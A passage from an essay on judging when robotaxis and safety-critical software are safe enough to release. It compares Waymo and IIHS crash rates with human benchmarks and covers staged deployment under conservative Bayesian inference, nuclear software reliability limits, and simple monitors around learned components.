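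The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, used a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with the federal regulator between 2021 and 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents such as a car being struck by the arm of a parking gate, which left 736 crashes. Most of these were too minor to have appeared in police data if a human had been driving. The researchers therefore read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They kept 159 crashes, 64 of which involved driverless Waymo cars.

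Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles on non-freeway roads in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate is 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that the sorting was subjective, but they counted doubtful cases against Waymo and did not correct for crashes that human drivers failed to report to the police.

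For injury crashes, the two counts can be compared city by city:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's count: Waymo / human | Difference | IIHS count: Waymo / human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 / 1.95 | −71% | 0.25 / 1.33 | −81% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 / 6.71 | −90% | 0.31 / 1.27 | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 / 2.49 | −65% | 0.39 / 1.73 | −77% |
| All cities studied | 0.67 / 3.77 | −82% | 0.28 / 1.49 | −81% |

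The totals are almost identical, but the results for individual cities differ. San Francisco is the best of the three cities by Waymo's count and narrowly the worst by the institute's. Most of the difference comes from the human benchmarks, because Waymo's injury rate for human drivers in San Francisco is five times the institute's. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest is probably due to geography, since the institute averaged over the whole urban area while Waymo gave more weight to the dense districts where its cars operate. Even using the institute's figure of 1.27 for human drivers, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be about half the human rate.

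For crashes of all severities, the institute found Waymo's rate 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two Waymo crashes, compared with an expected 1.9 for human drivers. In San Francisco, more than half of the recorded human crashes involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Drivers in San Francisco may report fewer minor collisions, in which case the 35% figure would understate Waymo's advantage.

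Outsiders cannot repeat this exercise for most other companies. Cruise, a robotaxi company that stopped driverless operation in 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that might have qualified, but it published no matching mileage, so nobody can compute a rate. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concludes that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but that current data collection would be inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

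### What 271 million miles reveal about deaths

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the American rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 3 deaths in 271 million miles. If a fleet is exactly as deadly as human drivers, the number of deaths follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ = 2.96, and the chances of a good record are

no deaths: exp(−μ) = 5%

at most one: exp(−μ) × (1 + μ) = 21%

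at most two: exp(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2) = 43%

At least two people have died in crashes that involved driverless Waymo cars. In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles per hour in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and a 27-year-old man died, according to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents. In September 2025, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a motorcyclist rear-ended a Waymo as it pulled into a parking lot, landed in the path of another car and died in hospital. Waymo's category for serious injuries and deaths contains about three crashes, so at most one other crash could have been fatal, unless the company had not yet obtained the police report for another.

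The national death rate is a poor comparison for this count because it measures deaths per mile, while Waymo's record counts cars involved in fatal crashes. The data of Teoh and colleagues allow a better comparison. Human drivers in the cities they studied were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, we would expect about six over 271 million miles. If Waymo had the same rate, it would have a 6% chance of two or fewer over that distance.

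The best estimate of Waymo's fatal crash rate from this record is about a third of the human rate. But with only two fatal crashes in 271 million miles, the true rate could be as high as 2.3 per 100 million miles at 95% confidence, a little above the human rate. A regulator who required a demonstrated improvement in deaths alone would have to wait for more data. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

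The evidence on serious injuries is far stronger. Waymo had three serious-injury crashes where 58 were expected, or 95% fewer. If the benchmark were exact, that would justify a claim of at least 87% fewer. Whether deaths fell by as much depends on how often a serious crash is fatal. Roughly one in ten is fatal in the human figures, but two of Waymo's three were fatal if they include both known fatal crashes. Three crashes are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to assume that deaths have also fallen by 95%.

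### Whose fault

Waymo counts every crash in which its cars hit something or were hit, regardless of fault, which it leaves to the courts. This is the right way to count for a rule about total harm. The benchmark for human drivers also includes crashes they didn't cause, such as being hit at a red light. Excluding such crashes only from Waymo's count would make its robotaxis look far safer than they are.

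Who was at fault still helps to explain the crash numbers. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 others something ran into it from another direction. In two, nothing touched the Waymo, and in the remaining four responsibility was mixed or unclear. *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, an earlier review by the same outlet, reached a similar conclusion. Both reviews relied heavily on crash reports written by Waymo. Using the same kind of report, the institute's researchers judged the Waymo to be the main contributor in 5 of the 64 crashes and possibly in 5 more.

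Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars were hit from behind at a rate 40% below that of human drivers, although the interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher. This suggests that Waymo cars do not often brake without good reason and cause crashes that get blamed on the driver behind.

### Which human

The average human crash rate includes crashes by drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues write that having lower crash rates than humans "does not mean an L4 deployment is 'safe'" (L4 is the industry's label for cars that need no human driver within set conditions). A licensing authority would not knowingly license a person who drove like the average of sober and drunk drivers, so one can ask why that standard should be enough to license a machine.

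The usual reply is that driverless cars should be compared with the average driver because that is who they replace. If a driverless car takes the place of a drunk driver, the harm that driver would have done should count in the comparison. This argument is convincing for a future in which driverless cars replace private cars of every kind, but less so for today's robotaxis, which mostly compete with taxi and ride-hailing drivers, who are presumably sober when they work. Waymo knows of no public data for calculating those drivers' crash rates.

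Waymo has compared its software in simulation with an ideal driver who is unimpaired and always watching the danger. It cannot calculate a crash rate for that driver, because nobody knows how many miles real people drive in that state. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re were able to use newer cars as a baseline, which made almost no difference to the result. Over 25 million miles, they found 92% fewer injury claims than for the overall population of vehicles, and 90% fewer than for vehicles built between 2018 and 2021.

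The choice of which human drivers to compare a car with matters less when the car is much safer than average. A car with 82% fewer injury crashes than average still beats any group of drivers whose rate is more than 18% of the average, which probably includes most careful drivers. A car that is 10% better than average could easily be worse than a sober driver, so whether it passes depends on which drivers it is compared with.

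### New victims and new kinds of crash

Total deaths can fall while risk shifts from one group to another. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 70 people in cars and 30 on foot each year, and driverless cars would kill 20 and 40. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 60, so positive risk balance permits release. But the risk to pedestrians, who did not choose to ride, would rise by a third. The German commission also set a limit here, holding that those who create mobility risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

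Regulators can meet this objection by requiring a positive balance for each group of road users. On Waymo's figures, its fleet would pass:

| Injury crashes involving | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 |

The independent evidence is too limited to confirm this. Teoh and colleagues found three Waymo crashes with cyclists, which put the crash rate 19% above the human rate, but the uncertainty interval runs from 62% below the human rate to almost four times the human rate.

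Even if every group is safer, some people will die who would have lived under the old system. The same is true of airbags, which have killed a few people and saved many more. Before release, nobody knows who these people will be, and everyone's chance of dying goes down, so each person has a reason to agree to the change. This reasoning fails for any group whose risk rises, which is why the change in each group's risk matters.

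Some of the reduction in injuries has little to do with driving, because nearly half of the Waymos in the institute's 64 crashes were empty and had nobody inside to hurt. The public still benefits from this if robotaxis replace car journeys. At Waymo's injury rate, a fleet could drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile it replaced before injuries increased. But when a passenger would otherwise have taken the train, the robotaxi replaces no driving, and each mile adds a little risk. The second aim of the British Act, safer roads overall, would cover this added risk, but a comparison of crashes per mile cannot detect it.

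Driverless cars also crash in ways that people rarely do. According to Understanding AI, Waymo's cars almost always err on the side of caution when they make mistakes, and the worst examples involve stopping in the wrong place. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco, where it stopped in a traffic lane just past an entrance ramp. Just over two minutes later, an SUV steered around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people complained of back pain.

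Waymo's comparison with human drivers does not count that crash against it. Police data list only the vehicles that collided, so to match them Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. The method is fair as long as robotaxis and people cause such crashes about equally often. If stopping in dangerous places is a typical failure of robotaxis, the comparison leaves out part of the harm they add.

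Failures that affect a whole fleet are also new. In April 2026, the robotaxis of the Chinese service Apollo Go suddenly stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. An average over past miles does not predict such an event, because those miles may include no example until one occurs.

### What an average can hide

In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites, as Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. Waymo's record through the end of that month still showed 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

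Both facts can be true because dangerous situations may make up a tiny share of the miles. Suppose a car crashes 85% less often than human drivers on ordinary roads but 50 times as often near closed ramps, which account for one mile in a thousand. Its overall rate is

0.999 × 0.15 + 0.001 × 50 = 0.20

of the human rate. The car is 80% better on average, and road workers still have good reason to fear it.

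Defenders of the rule can answer that nobody has to rely on the average alone, as the recall shows. Regulators can require a positive balance overall and also demand the repair of any specific danger that comes to light, as they do with ordinary cars. This answer works for dangers that someone has noticed, but other unsafe scenarios stay hidden in the average until they cause enough incidents to attract attention.

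The average also applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider the cars' restriction to pre-mapped urban roads a limitation. Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways, and none of the five cities it covers gets much snow.

### A comparison that arrives after release

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and drove about 74,000 miles there that year without a human driver. Humans would have had 0.14 injury crashes over that distance at the rate in Waymo's current benchmark, so no count of crashes could have shown whether the cars were better or worse than human drivers.

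How long the comparison takes depends on the harm being measured. At the human rates given above, a fleet with a perfect record needs about 800,000 miles to show at 95% confidence that it causes fewer injury crashes than human drivers. It needs about 14 million miles for serious injuries and about 136 million for fatal crashes. Someone has to permit that driving before the comparison can be made.

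Developers can instead try to predict the balance between the harm a system would prevent and the harm it would add. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of a human driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are good evidence about the harm a driverless car would prevent. They don't measure the harm it would add, because records of human crashes don't include failures specific to driverless cars, such as stopping on a freeway because the car isn't permitted to drive there. Developers need both quantities to establish a positive balance, and before release they know less about the added harm.

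Waymo decides on each release through its readiness review and safety case. Afterwards, it compares its cars' crash statistics with those of human drivers to check whether those decisions were right, but it does not claim that the statistics show a car is safe enough to release.

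## Releasing a little and expanding on a safe record

A robotaxi fleet must be allowed to drive before anyone can compare it with human drivers. Staged deployment limits how much harm the fleet can do. The operator begins with a few vehicles in a small area and adds more only while they operate safely.

### Why exposure should start small

Suppose a robotaxi is ten times as deadly as the average American driver, and nobody knows it. At 1.09 deaths per 10 million miles, a fleet that drives a billion miles in its first year would kill about 109 people, compared with 11 for human drivers over the same distance. If its maker limits the fleet to a million miles, the expected number of deaths falls to 0.11 because far fewer people encounter the car, though it is just as dangerous per mile.

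A small fleet is also easier to withdraw, and its engineers can study every near miss. If the first stage goes well, they have some reason to trust the car in a larger fleet.

The hard part is deciding how much larger to make the next stage. Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, gives a system that has run without failure only even odds of doing so for as long again. To be 90% sure that the next stage will be accident-free, this observer could allow only a ninth of the distance already driven. Starting from 10,000 miles, a fleet would need almost a hundred stages to reach 275 million miles, the distance that would bound its death rate at the human level. Expanding faster with the same confidence requires evidence about the car from sources other than driving it.

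### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually have such knowledge. They know how they designed the car, how it performed in simulation, and whether it has a separate emergency brake. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor has to turn this knowledge into a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability to every range of failure rates. Hardly anyone can justify so much detail, so assessors tend to pick a curve that looks plausible or simplifies the mathematics. The curve's shape adds assumptions that nobody has defended, and a short record without failures contains too little data to correct them.

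Conservative Bayesian inference requires less of the assessor. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, developed a version for automated cars in which the assessor states three things:

- the engineering goal, ε, which is the failure rate the developers aimed for, such as a hundredth of the human death rate
- the confidence, θ, that the car already meets this goal before it drives on public roads
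- a floor, which is a rate no car could beat, since even perfect software cannot stop a tyre from bursting on a highway

The assessor wants to know how confident to be, after n miles without a death, that the true death rate is below some limit p. Infinitely many prior distributions agree with the three statements, and Zhao and colleagues prove which one gives the lowest confidence. They first replace any such distribution with three lumps of probability that give the same confidence: one at or below the goal, one between the goal and p, and one above p. They then move the middle lump above p, which always lowers the confidence.

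Finally, they shift the two remaining lumps to the most damaging positions. For a record without deaths, the good lump goes to exactly ε, the highest rate that still meets the goal, where a clean record is least likely. The bad lump goes just above p, where an unacceptable car has the best chance of a clean record. The guaranteed confidence is then

θ·exp(−εn) / [θ·exp(−εn) + (1 − θ)·exp(−pn)]

An assessor who is 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% sure that it is at least as safe as they are. One who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. The zero-failure bound requires 275 million whatever the assessor believes, so the conservative method can require more or fewer miles than the bound. No amount of driving without a death will support a claim that the car is more than a hundred times safer, because the assessor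 gave no reason to believe that.

The worst-case prior distribution depends on which measure is being calculated. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, show that an assessor who uses the worst case for one measure, such as the expected death rate, to calculate another gets a result that is too optimistic. Someone who intuitively picks a prior that looks pessimistic runs the same risk.

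### A system that is probably flawless

The method is simplest when the assessor believes a system may have no dangerous fault. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, proved the result for this case. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure a system has no such fault, but doesn't know how likely it is to crash if it has one. Before the system has driven, the guaranteed chance of no accident is 0.90, since a faulty system might crash at once.

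Now suppose the system completes a period without an accident. Let y be the chance that a flawed system would have done so. Its chance of getting through two equal periods is y², so the chance that the actual system survives the second period is

(0.9 + 0.1y²) / (0.9 + 0.1y)

The assessor does not know y, so has to use the value that makes this fraction smallest. The fraction is larger when y is close to 0, because the first period would almost certainly have exposed the flaw, and when y is close to 1, because the flaw is then so rare that it will probably do no harm in the second period either. Setting the derivative to zero gives y² + 18y − 9 = 0, so the worst value is y = 0.487, and the fraction is 0.974.

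This agrees with Strigini and Povyakalo, who put the figure for this case above 95%. One safe period has reduced the largest possible risk for the next period from 10% to 2.6%. The observer with a flat prior would put that risk at 50%. An assessor who used the conservative method without stating any belief would get no guarantee, because the worst case would be a system about to fail.

The same example shows how an ordinary prior can mislead. Suppose the assessor fills in the unknown 10% by treating every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After 1,000 trips without a failure, the assessor would put the risk of a failure in the next 1,000 at about 1 in 18,000, when the worst case consistent with the same 90% belief is 1 in 38. The estimate is so low because, under this prior, a flawed system would fail on half of all trips on average. That looks very pessimistic, but a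 system that bad would hardly ever complete 1,000 trips, so the clean record almost rules it out.

### Turning the guarantee into a schedule

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, use this theorem to decide how fast a fleet may grow. The decision maker chooses the required probability of no accident, and the theorem gives the amount of future operation for which that probability holds. They call this amount the confidence horizon. It is a fixed multiple of the accident-free operation so far, and the multiple depends on how confident the assessor was at the start:

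| Next stage, as a multiple of all past operation | Initial confidence needed for 90% | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence and requires 95% can therefore permit each stage to be three times as long as all the driving before it. A fleet that starts with 10,000 miles would pass 275 million miles after eight such stages. In the bottom row, the initial confidence is almost as high as the required confidence, so the driving contributes very little.

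Bishop and colleagues give an example in which test cars each drive 10,000 kilometres a month. The decision maker is 80% sure that the cars have at most one accident per 100 million kilometres and wants a 90% chance of no accident in each stage. A car with that accident rate has only a 1% chance of an accident over the first million kilometres, so the decision maker can treat it as flawless for the time being. One car drives for a month, then three cars, then nine. After three months they have completed 13 vehicle-months, which justifies 39 more, or about 4.3 months for the nine cars.

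The rule cannot authorise the first month, because there is no safe record yet to multiply by three. The chance of no accident in that month is guaranteed to be only at least 80%, which is below the standard for every later stage. Someone has to accept this risk on other grounds or reduce it, for instance by keeping a trained driver on board.

The total risk across successive stages has a limit. If the system has an 80% chance of being flawless, the chance that it ever has an accident is at most 20%, however many stages there are. This limit loosens once the fleet has driven so far that even a very low accident rate matters.

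A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster than a constant one. In another example, five vehicles work for two years in a restricted environment such as a mine, which justifies five times as much further operation. That would last the same five vehicles ten years, but only about ten months if a factory starts adding ten vehicles a month. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the horizon above 15 months, which gives the operator more time to notice a problem.

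### When the first accident happens

A single accident caused by the system proves that it is not flawless, so the guarantee no longer holds. Strigini and Povyakalo defend this, arguing that people normally take a supposedly faultless product out of service when it fails. Bishop and colleagues agree for the early stages, when an accident would be a strong warning. But a car that averages one accident per 100 million kilometres has about a 50% chance of having one in the first 70 million, so any successful fleet will eventually drive too far for this method to remain usable.

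The version with an engineering goal can account for accidents, but even one can greatly increase the mileage it requires. After one death, an assessor who was 90% sure that the system met the goal needs 3.9 billion miles to support a claim that a flat prior would support after 1.15 billion. Popov (2026), in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, considers the method too brittle for practical use, because one or two accidents make its predictions extremely pessimistic.

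Popov also objects that it can be slightly too optimistic when there are no accidents, because it uses a single accident rate for all driving conditions. In an invented example, five cars each drive 100 miles without an accident, but they meet the most dangerous of five conditions in 25% of those miles instead of the expected 10%. Popov's numbers imply that the expected accident rate rises from 2.29 to 2.45 per 1,000 miles, despite the clean record. Staged deployment is especially prone to this problem because operators tend to expand into harder conditions. Evidence from the old setting may then count for little. In an example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 clean scenarios in the old setting replace only about 120 in the new one.

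### Where the 90% could come from

The schedule is only as reliable as the assessor's initial confidence. If the evidence supports only 50% confidence instead of 90%, the risk of failure during a second equal period could be as high as 17%, instead of 2.6%.

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two ways to estimate the probability that a product has no faults. An organisation may have used the same process to build similar products that turned out fault-free. Or it may know roughly how many faults there were to begin with and what share its checks catch. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for track records, eight fault-free products out of eight would justify a 90% probability that the next one is fault-free. But nobody can be certain that those eight had no faults, only that they passed many checks and ran for a long time without trouble.

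Expensive development does not guarantee a high figure. Bishop and colleagues recall that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first control system of the Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy it. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) were still proposing experiments to test whether following a standard justifies confidence that software has no faults.

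The kind of system matters too. Bishop and colleagues find a high probability of flawlessness plausible for a simple safety monitor in a mine or factory, such as one that brakes when a laser sensor detects a fixed obstacle. They do not claim it for cars sold to the public, which meet far more complicated dangers and must also reach their destinations in reasonable time. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) says nobody can expect driving software to be free of faults, because it relies on imperfect machine learning.

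For a robotaxi, the assessor can claim at most 90% confidence that the failure rate is extremely low. Simulation, separate safety monitors and checks of the learned components help support that claim, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that how to justify beliefs strong enough for cars still requires investigation. Their mathematics prevents the assessor from adding unjustified assumptions to the 90%, but it cannot show that the 90% itself was justified.

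### Positive trust balance

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Michael Wagner proposed a way to decide without such a figure. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, they accept that a developer may have good reason to expect a car to be safer than human drivers and still be unable to rule out that it is worse. They would allow release if four things make up for the missing confidence:

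- as much analysis, simulation and testing as is reasonably practicable
- rigorous engineering, including established safety standards for all the conventional software
- feedback from the field, which the developer uses to correct problems and reduce the uncertainty
- a strong and transparent safety culture

They illustrate the gap with a generous test programme of 10 billion simulated miles, 100 million miles of recorded road data to feed the simulations, and 10 million miles of road tests. A kind of event that occurs once per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recorded data and a 90% chance of being absent from the road tests. Many such kinds of event may together be common enough to make the car more dangerous than a human driver.

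The feedback has to work faster than an ordinary recall, in which a manufacturer may wait for a clear pattern of crashes. Koopman and Wagner want developers to respond to every incident, including near misses. They recommend the safety performance indicators in UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products. Such an indicator might track how often the car passes too close to a cyclist. If near misses are much more common than crashes, engineers can find and fix many causes before anyone gets hurt.

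Koopman and Wagner also warn developers against setting low safety goals for the first release on the grounds that later updates will fix the bugs, and against using the immaturity of machine learning as an excuse to neglect well-known practices elsewhere.

This proposal suits learned systems better than demanding proof that nobody can provide, but much of it is promises about what the developer will do after release, when stopping the fleet is expensive. An outsider can check test reports and count near misses, but has to judge a safety culture from documents, interviews and past conduct. A regulator could make the promises firmer by agreeing with the company in advance which indicators it must report and at what levels it must stop the fleet.

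### What a clean start proves

Koopman is much more critical of expansion that relies on mileage alone. The outline of a talk, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), calls "safety testing" without a driver unsafe and adds that bootstrapping won't fix this. According to the summary in *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), Koopman argues that other road users are exposed to undue risk by arguments from accident-free miles, arguments that a system is "probably perfect", and the phased release of updates.

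A short calculation supports the objection. The robotaxi that is ten times as deadly as human drivers would cause 0.11 deaths on average in its first million miles, so it would have a exp(−0.109), or 90%, chance of completing them without a death. The first stage is tolerable because its expected harm is small, but for the same reason, completing it without a death is weak evidence of safety. If an assessor began with a 10% chance that the car was this dangerous and a 90% chance that it was very safe, a million miles without a death would lower the probability that it was dangerous only to about 9%.

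The table follows a fleet that makes each new stage three times as long as all its previous driving:

| Total miles | Chance of no deaths if ten times as deadly as human drivers | If as deadly as human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 90% | 99% |
| 4 million | 65% | 96% |
| 16 million | 17% | 84% |
| 64 million | 0.1% | 50% |

Defenders of staged deployment can reply that the theorem already allows for lucky starts. Its worst case is a flawed system with about an even chance of a clean first period, so the next stage can be only a few times longer. In the table, the schedule also eventually exposes the dangerous car. If the operator stops at the first death, the car kills about one person instead of 109.

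That reply depends on the operator stopping. Zhao and colleagues describe a plausible alternative in which a company blames the first death on bad luck and asks permission to continue. The request would have some basis, since a car only as safe as human drivers has an even chance of causing a death within 64 million miles. A rule for stopping is therefore more credible if the company and the regulator agree on it before the first crash.

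Operators can also track more frequent events, such as injury crashes. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A car ten times worse would have only a 2% chance of driving 100,000 miles without an injury crash. Operators can therefore use injury counts to quickly detect a car that drives badly in general, but not one with a rare and deadly flaw.

Koopman proposes basing each expansion on the safety case instead of the mileage. Suppose the case assumes that the car notices every pedestrian at a crossing in time to stop. If the car overlooks one and nobody gets hurt, the mileage record is unaffected, but the assumption has failed and expansion should stop until engineers understand why. Each stage would be more informative, though it could test only the assumptions that engineers wrote down and know how to monitor.

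### People who did not agree to take part

Pedestrians cannot easily avoid early robotaxis, although passengers can refuse to ride in them. The people on the streets where the cars first operate bear most of the initial risk, while the company gains experience and revenue and future users gain a safer car. Koopman told a committee of the US Congress in 2023 that companies have significant incentives to cut corners on safety "to the detriment of other road users" (Koopman (2023), in *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*).

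Learner drivers also practise on public roads without pedestrians' consent. Koopman and Wagner explain that society accepts this because licensing combines a minimum age, supervised instruction, a short test and compulsory insurance, and relies on long experience of how human abilities develop. No one has comparable experience with a new driving system.

Asking every pedestrian for consent is impossible, and if consent were required, a single refusal would block any new vehicle. People have good reason to accept cars that lower their own risk, but in the first stages nobody can show that robotaxis do. The next best thing is a decision by a body that answers to the public and can see the evidence. *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, 2023) treats who decides that a car is safe enough, and on what data, as the leading ethical issue. When the company alone decides and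 keeps the data to itself, the people on the streets where it operates have no say, even indirectly.

Consent to a small average risk would not excuse careless driving towards a particular person. Koopman (2024) gives the example of a Cruise robotaxi that accelerated towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk on 2 October 2023. Another car hit the pedestrian, which Koopman considers readily predictable, and the robotaxi later moved with the pedestrian underneath it. Koopman argues that good safety statistics are irrelevant to whether such driving was negligent, just as a good record does not entitle a human driver to run a red light.

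## Relying on design limits, good practice and structured argument

Some engineers and regulators decide whether to release a system without calculating how often it will fail, much as a court can decide whether a driver took proper care without calculating that driver's crash rate. They ask how the system's makers have limited the damage a failure can do, how well the makers did their work, and whether their argument for its safety survives criticism.

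### A ceiling on claims for software

A nuclear reactor has protection systems that shut it down when something goes wrong, and engineers call each occasion that requires a shutdown a demand. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), limits how much an operator may rely on software to respond. In ONR's guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the best claim that anyone can justify for a single computer-based system is one failure in 10,000 demands. Without a robust justification, the operator may claim no better than about three failures in ten demands.

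To justify the system, the operator shows that the developers did excellent work at every stage, and a team independent of the supplier then searches the finished product for faults. If that team finds many, the evidence of excellent work also loses its value. ONR also recommends statistical testing. About 46,000 representative tests without a failure support the strongest claim at 99% confidence, which agrees with the zero-failure bound.

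Many reactors need better protection than one failure in 10,000 demands, and for these ONR generally expects a second system that uses simple hardware and no software. At Sizewell B, the overall requirement was one failure in 10 million demands. The designers typically credited the primary system with one failure in 1,000 and the secondary system with one in 10,000, and multiplied the two. They could justify multiplying because the secondary system was simple hardware, unlikely to fail for the same reasons as a computer.

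Multiplying the failure probabilities is much harder to defend when both systems are computers. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026) sets out the common position of eleven regulators and technical organisations from nine countries. It points out that the chance of both systems failing together can lie anywhere between zero and the failure probability of the better one. With the Sizewell figures, two computers could at worst fail together once in 10,000 demands, a thousand times as often as multiplication suggests. The task force forbids operators to replace one system that fails once in 10,000 demands with four that each fail once in ten, although the product of the four probabilities is the same.

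The ceiling is a convention, and Littlewood and Strigini were right that no theorem imposes it on every program. The task force requires "extreme caution" towards stronger claims but does not rule them out, and ONR accepts that better techniques might one day justify them. A fixed ceiling is useful because it makes designers plan for software failure from the start. It also prevents an operator under pressure to finish a plant from closing a gap in its calculation by declaring the software ten times more reliable.

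These figures are for conventional software. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. They conclude that the system's trustworthiness may have to come from its architecture, such as conventional devices that limit what the AI component can do.

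### A simple monitor around a learned component

The usual method is to add a monitor, a simpler system that checks what the learned component is doing and takes over when that component is about to do something dangerous. A monitor on a car might compare the planned speed with the distance to the nearest obstacle and brake if the car could not stop in time. It only has to detect unsafe actions, not find the best route through traffic.

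A monitor's logic can be small enough for engineers to test completely. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test environment that ran 320 cases per second on each processor core. At that rate, a 32-core computer could try every possible input to a program that reads three 8-bit numbers and three on-off signals, about 134 million combinations, within a day. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) describes a network that helps keep a taxiing aircraft near the centreline by reading camera images, each made up of 216,000 numbers. Engineers cannot test this network on every input, because even if each number could take only two values, there would be more possible images than atoms in the observable universe.

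If a monitor fails independently of the learned planner it checks, engineers can justify a very low combined failure rate without showing that either part is extremely reliable. Suppose the planner issues a dangerous command once every 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one such command in 10,000. A dangerous command then gets through once every 10 million hours. Engineers can measure the planner's rate in several thousand hours and test the monitor with about 30,000 staged commands.

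Now suppose that a share s of the dangerous commands comes from a cause that also disables the monitor, such as spray on a sensor that both of them use. The rate at which commands get through is

(1/1,000) × [s + (1 − s)/10,000] per hour

| Share of dangerous commands with a cause that also disables the monitor | A dangerous command gets through once every |
|---|---|
| None | 10 million hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 million hours |
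| 1 in 1,000 | 910,000 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 99,000 hours |
| 1 in 10 | 10,000 hours |

If the share is 1 in 100, making the monitor ten times more reliable lengthens the interval by less than 1%. Giving the monitor a different sensor would help more. The nuclear task force recommends this kind of separation, which it calls functional diversity. For example, one system may shut down the reactor when the temperature is too high, and the other when the pressure is too high.

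Showing by driving that the shared causes are rare again takes too many hours. Staged commands test the monitor only against failures that the engineers thought of. To show at 95% confidence that it misses no more than one in 10,000 of the dangerous commands that arise in real driving, they would have to see it catch about 30,000 of them in a row. The planner produces one every 1,000 hours, so the test would take about 30 million hours, as long as testing the whole car for the combined rate. A monitor does, however, replace a claim about a failure rate with a claim about independence, which is easier to argue about because engineers can examine the wiring, sensors and physics behind it.

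Combining several learned sensors raises the same difficulty. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for autonomous-system safety arguments for Britain's defence laboratory, give the example of five independent sensors that are each right 90% of the time. A majority vote among them is wrong 0.9% of the time. But if rain blinds all five in 2% of cases, and each is still right 90% of the time overall, the vote is wrong about 2.5% of the time, nearly three times as often. They expect some dependence between real sensors, for instance because their training data all left out the same object.

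A monitor can watch different things, and Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which a British safety consultancy wrote for ONR, discusses the weaknesses of each approach:

- An environment monitor checks that the conditions are ones the component can handle. It works for simple limits such as wind speed, but recognising that an image is unlike the training data may itself require a learned component. Adelard advises against relying heavily on such detectors at present.
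- A health monitor looks for signs of trouble inside the component, such as low confidence in its own output. Adelard warns that these confidence values are not probabilities, so nobody should use them to calculate reliability.
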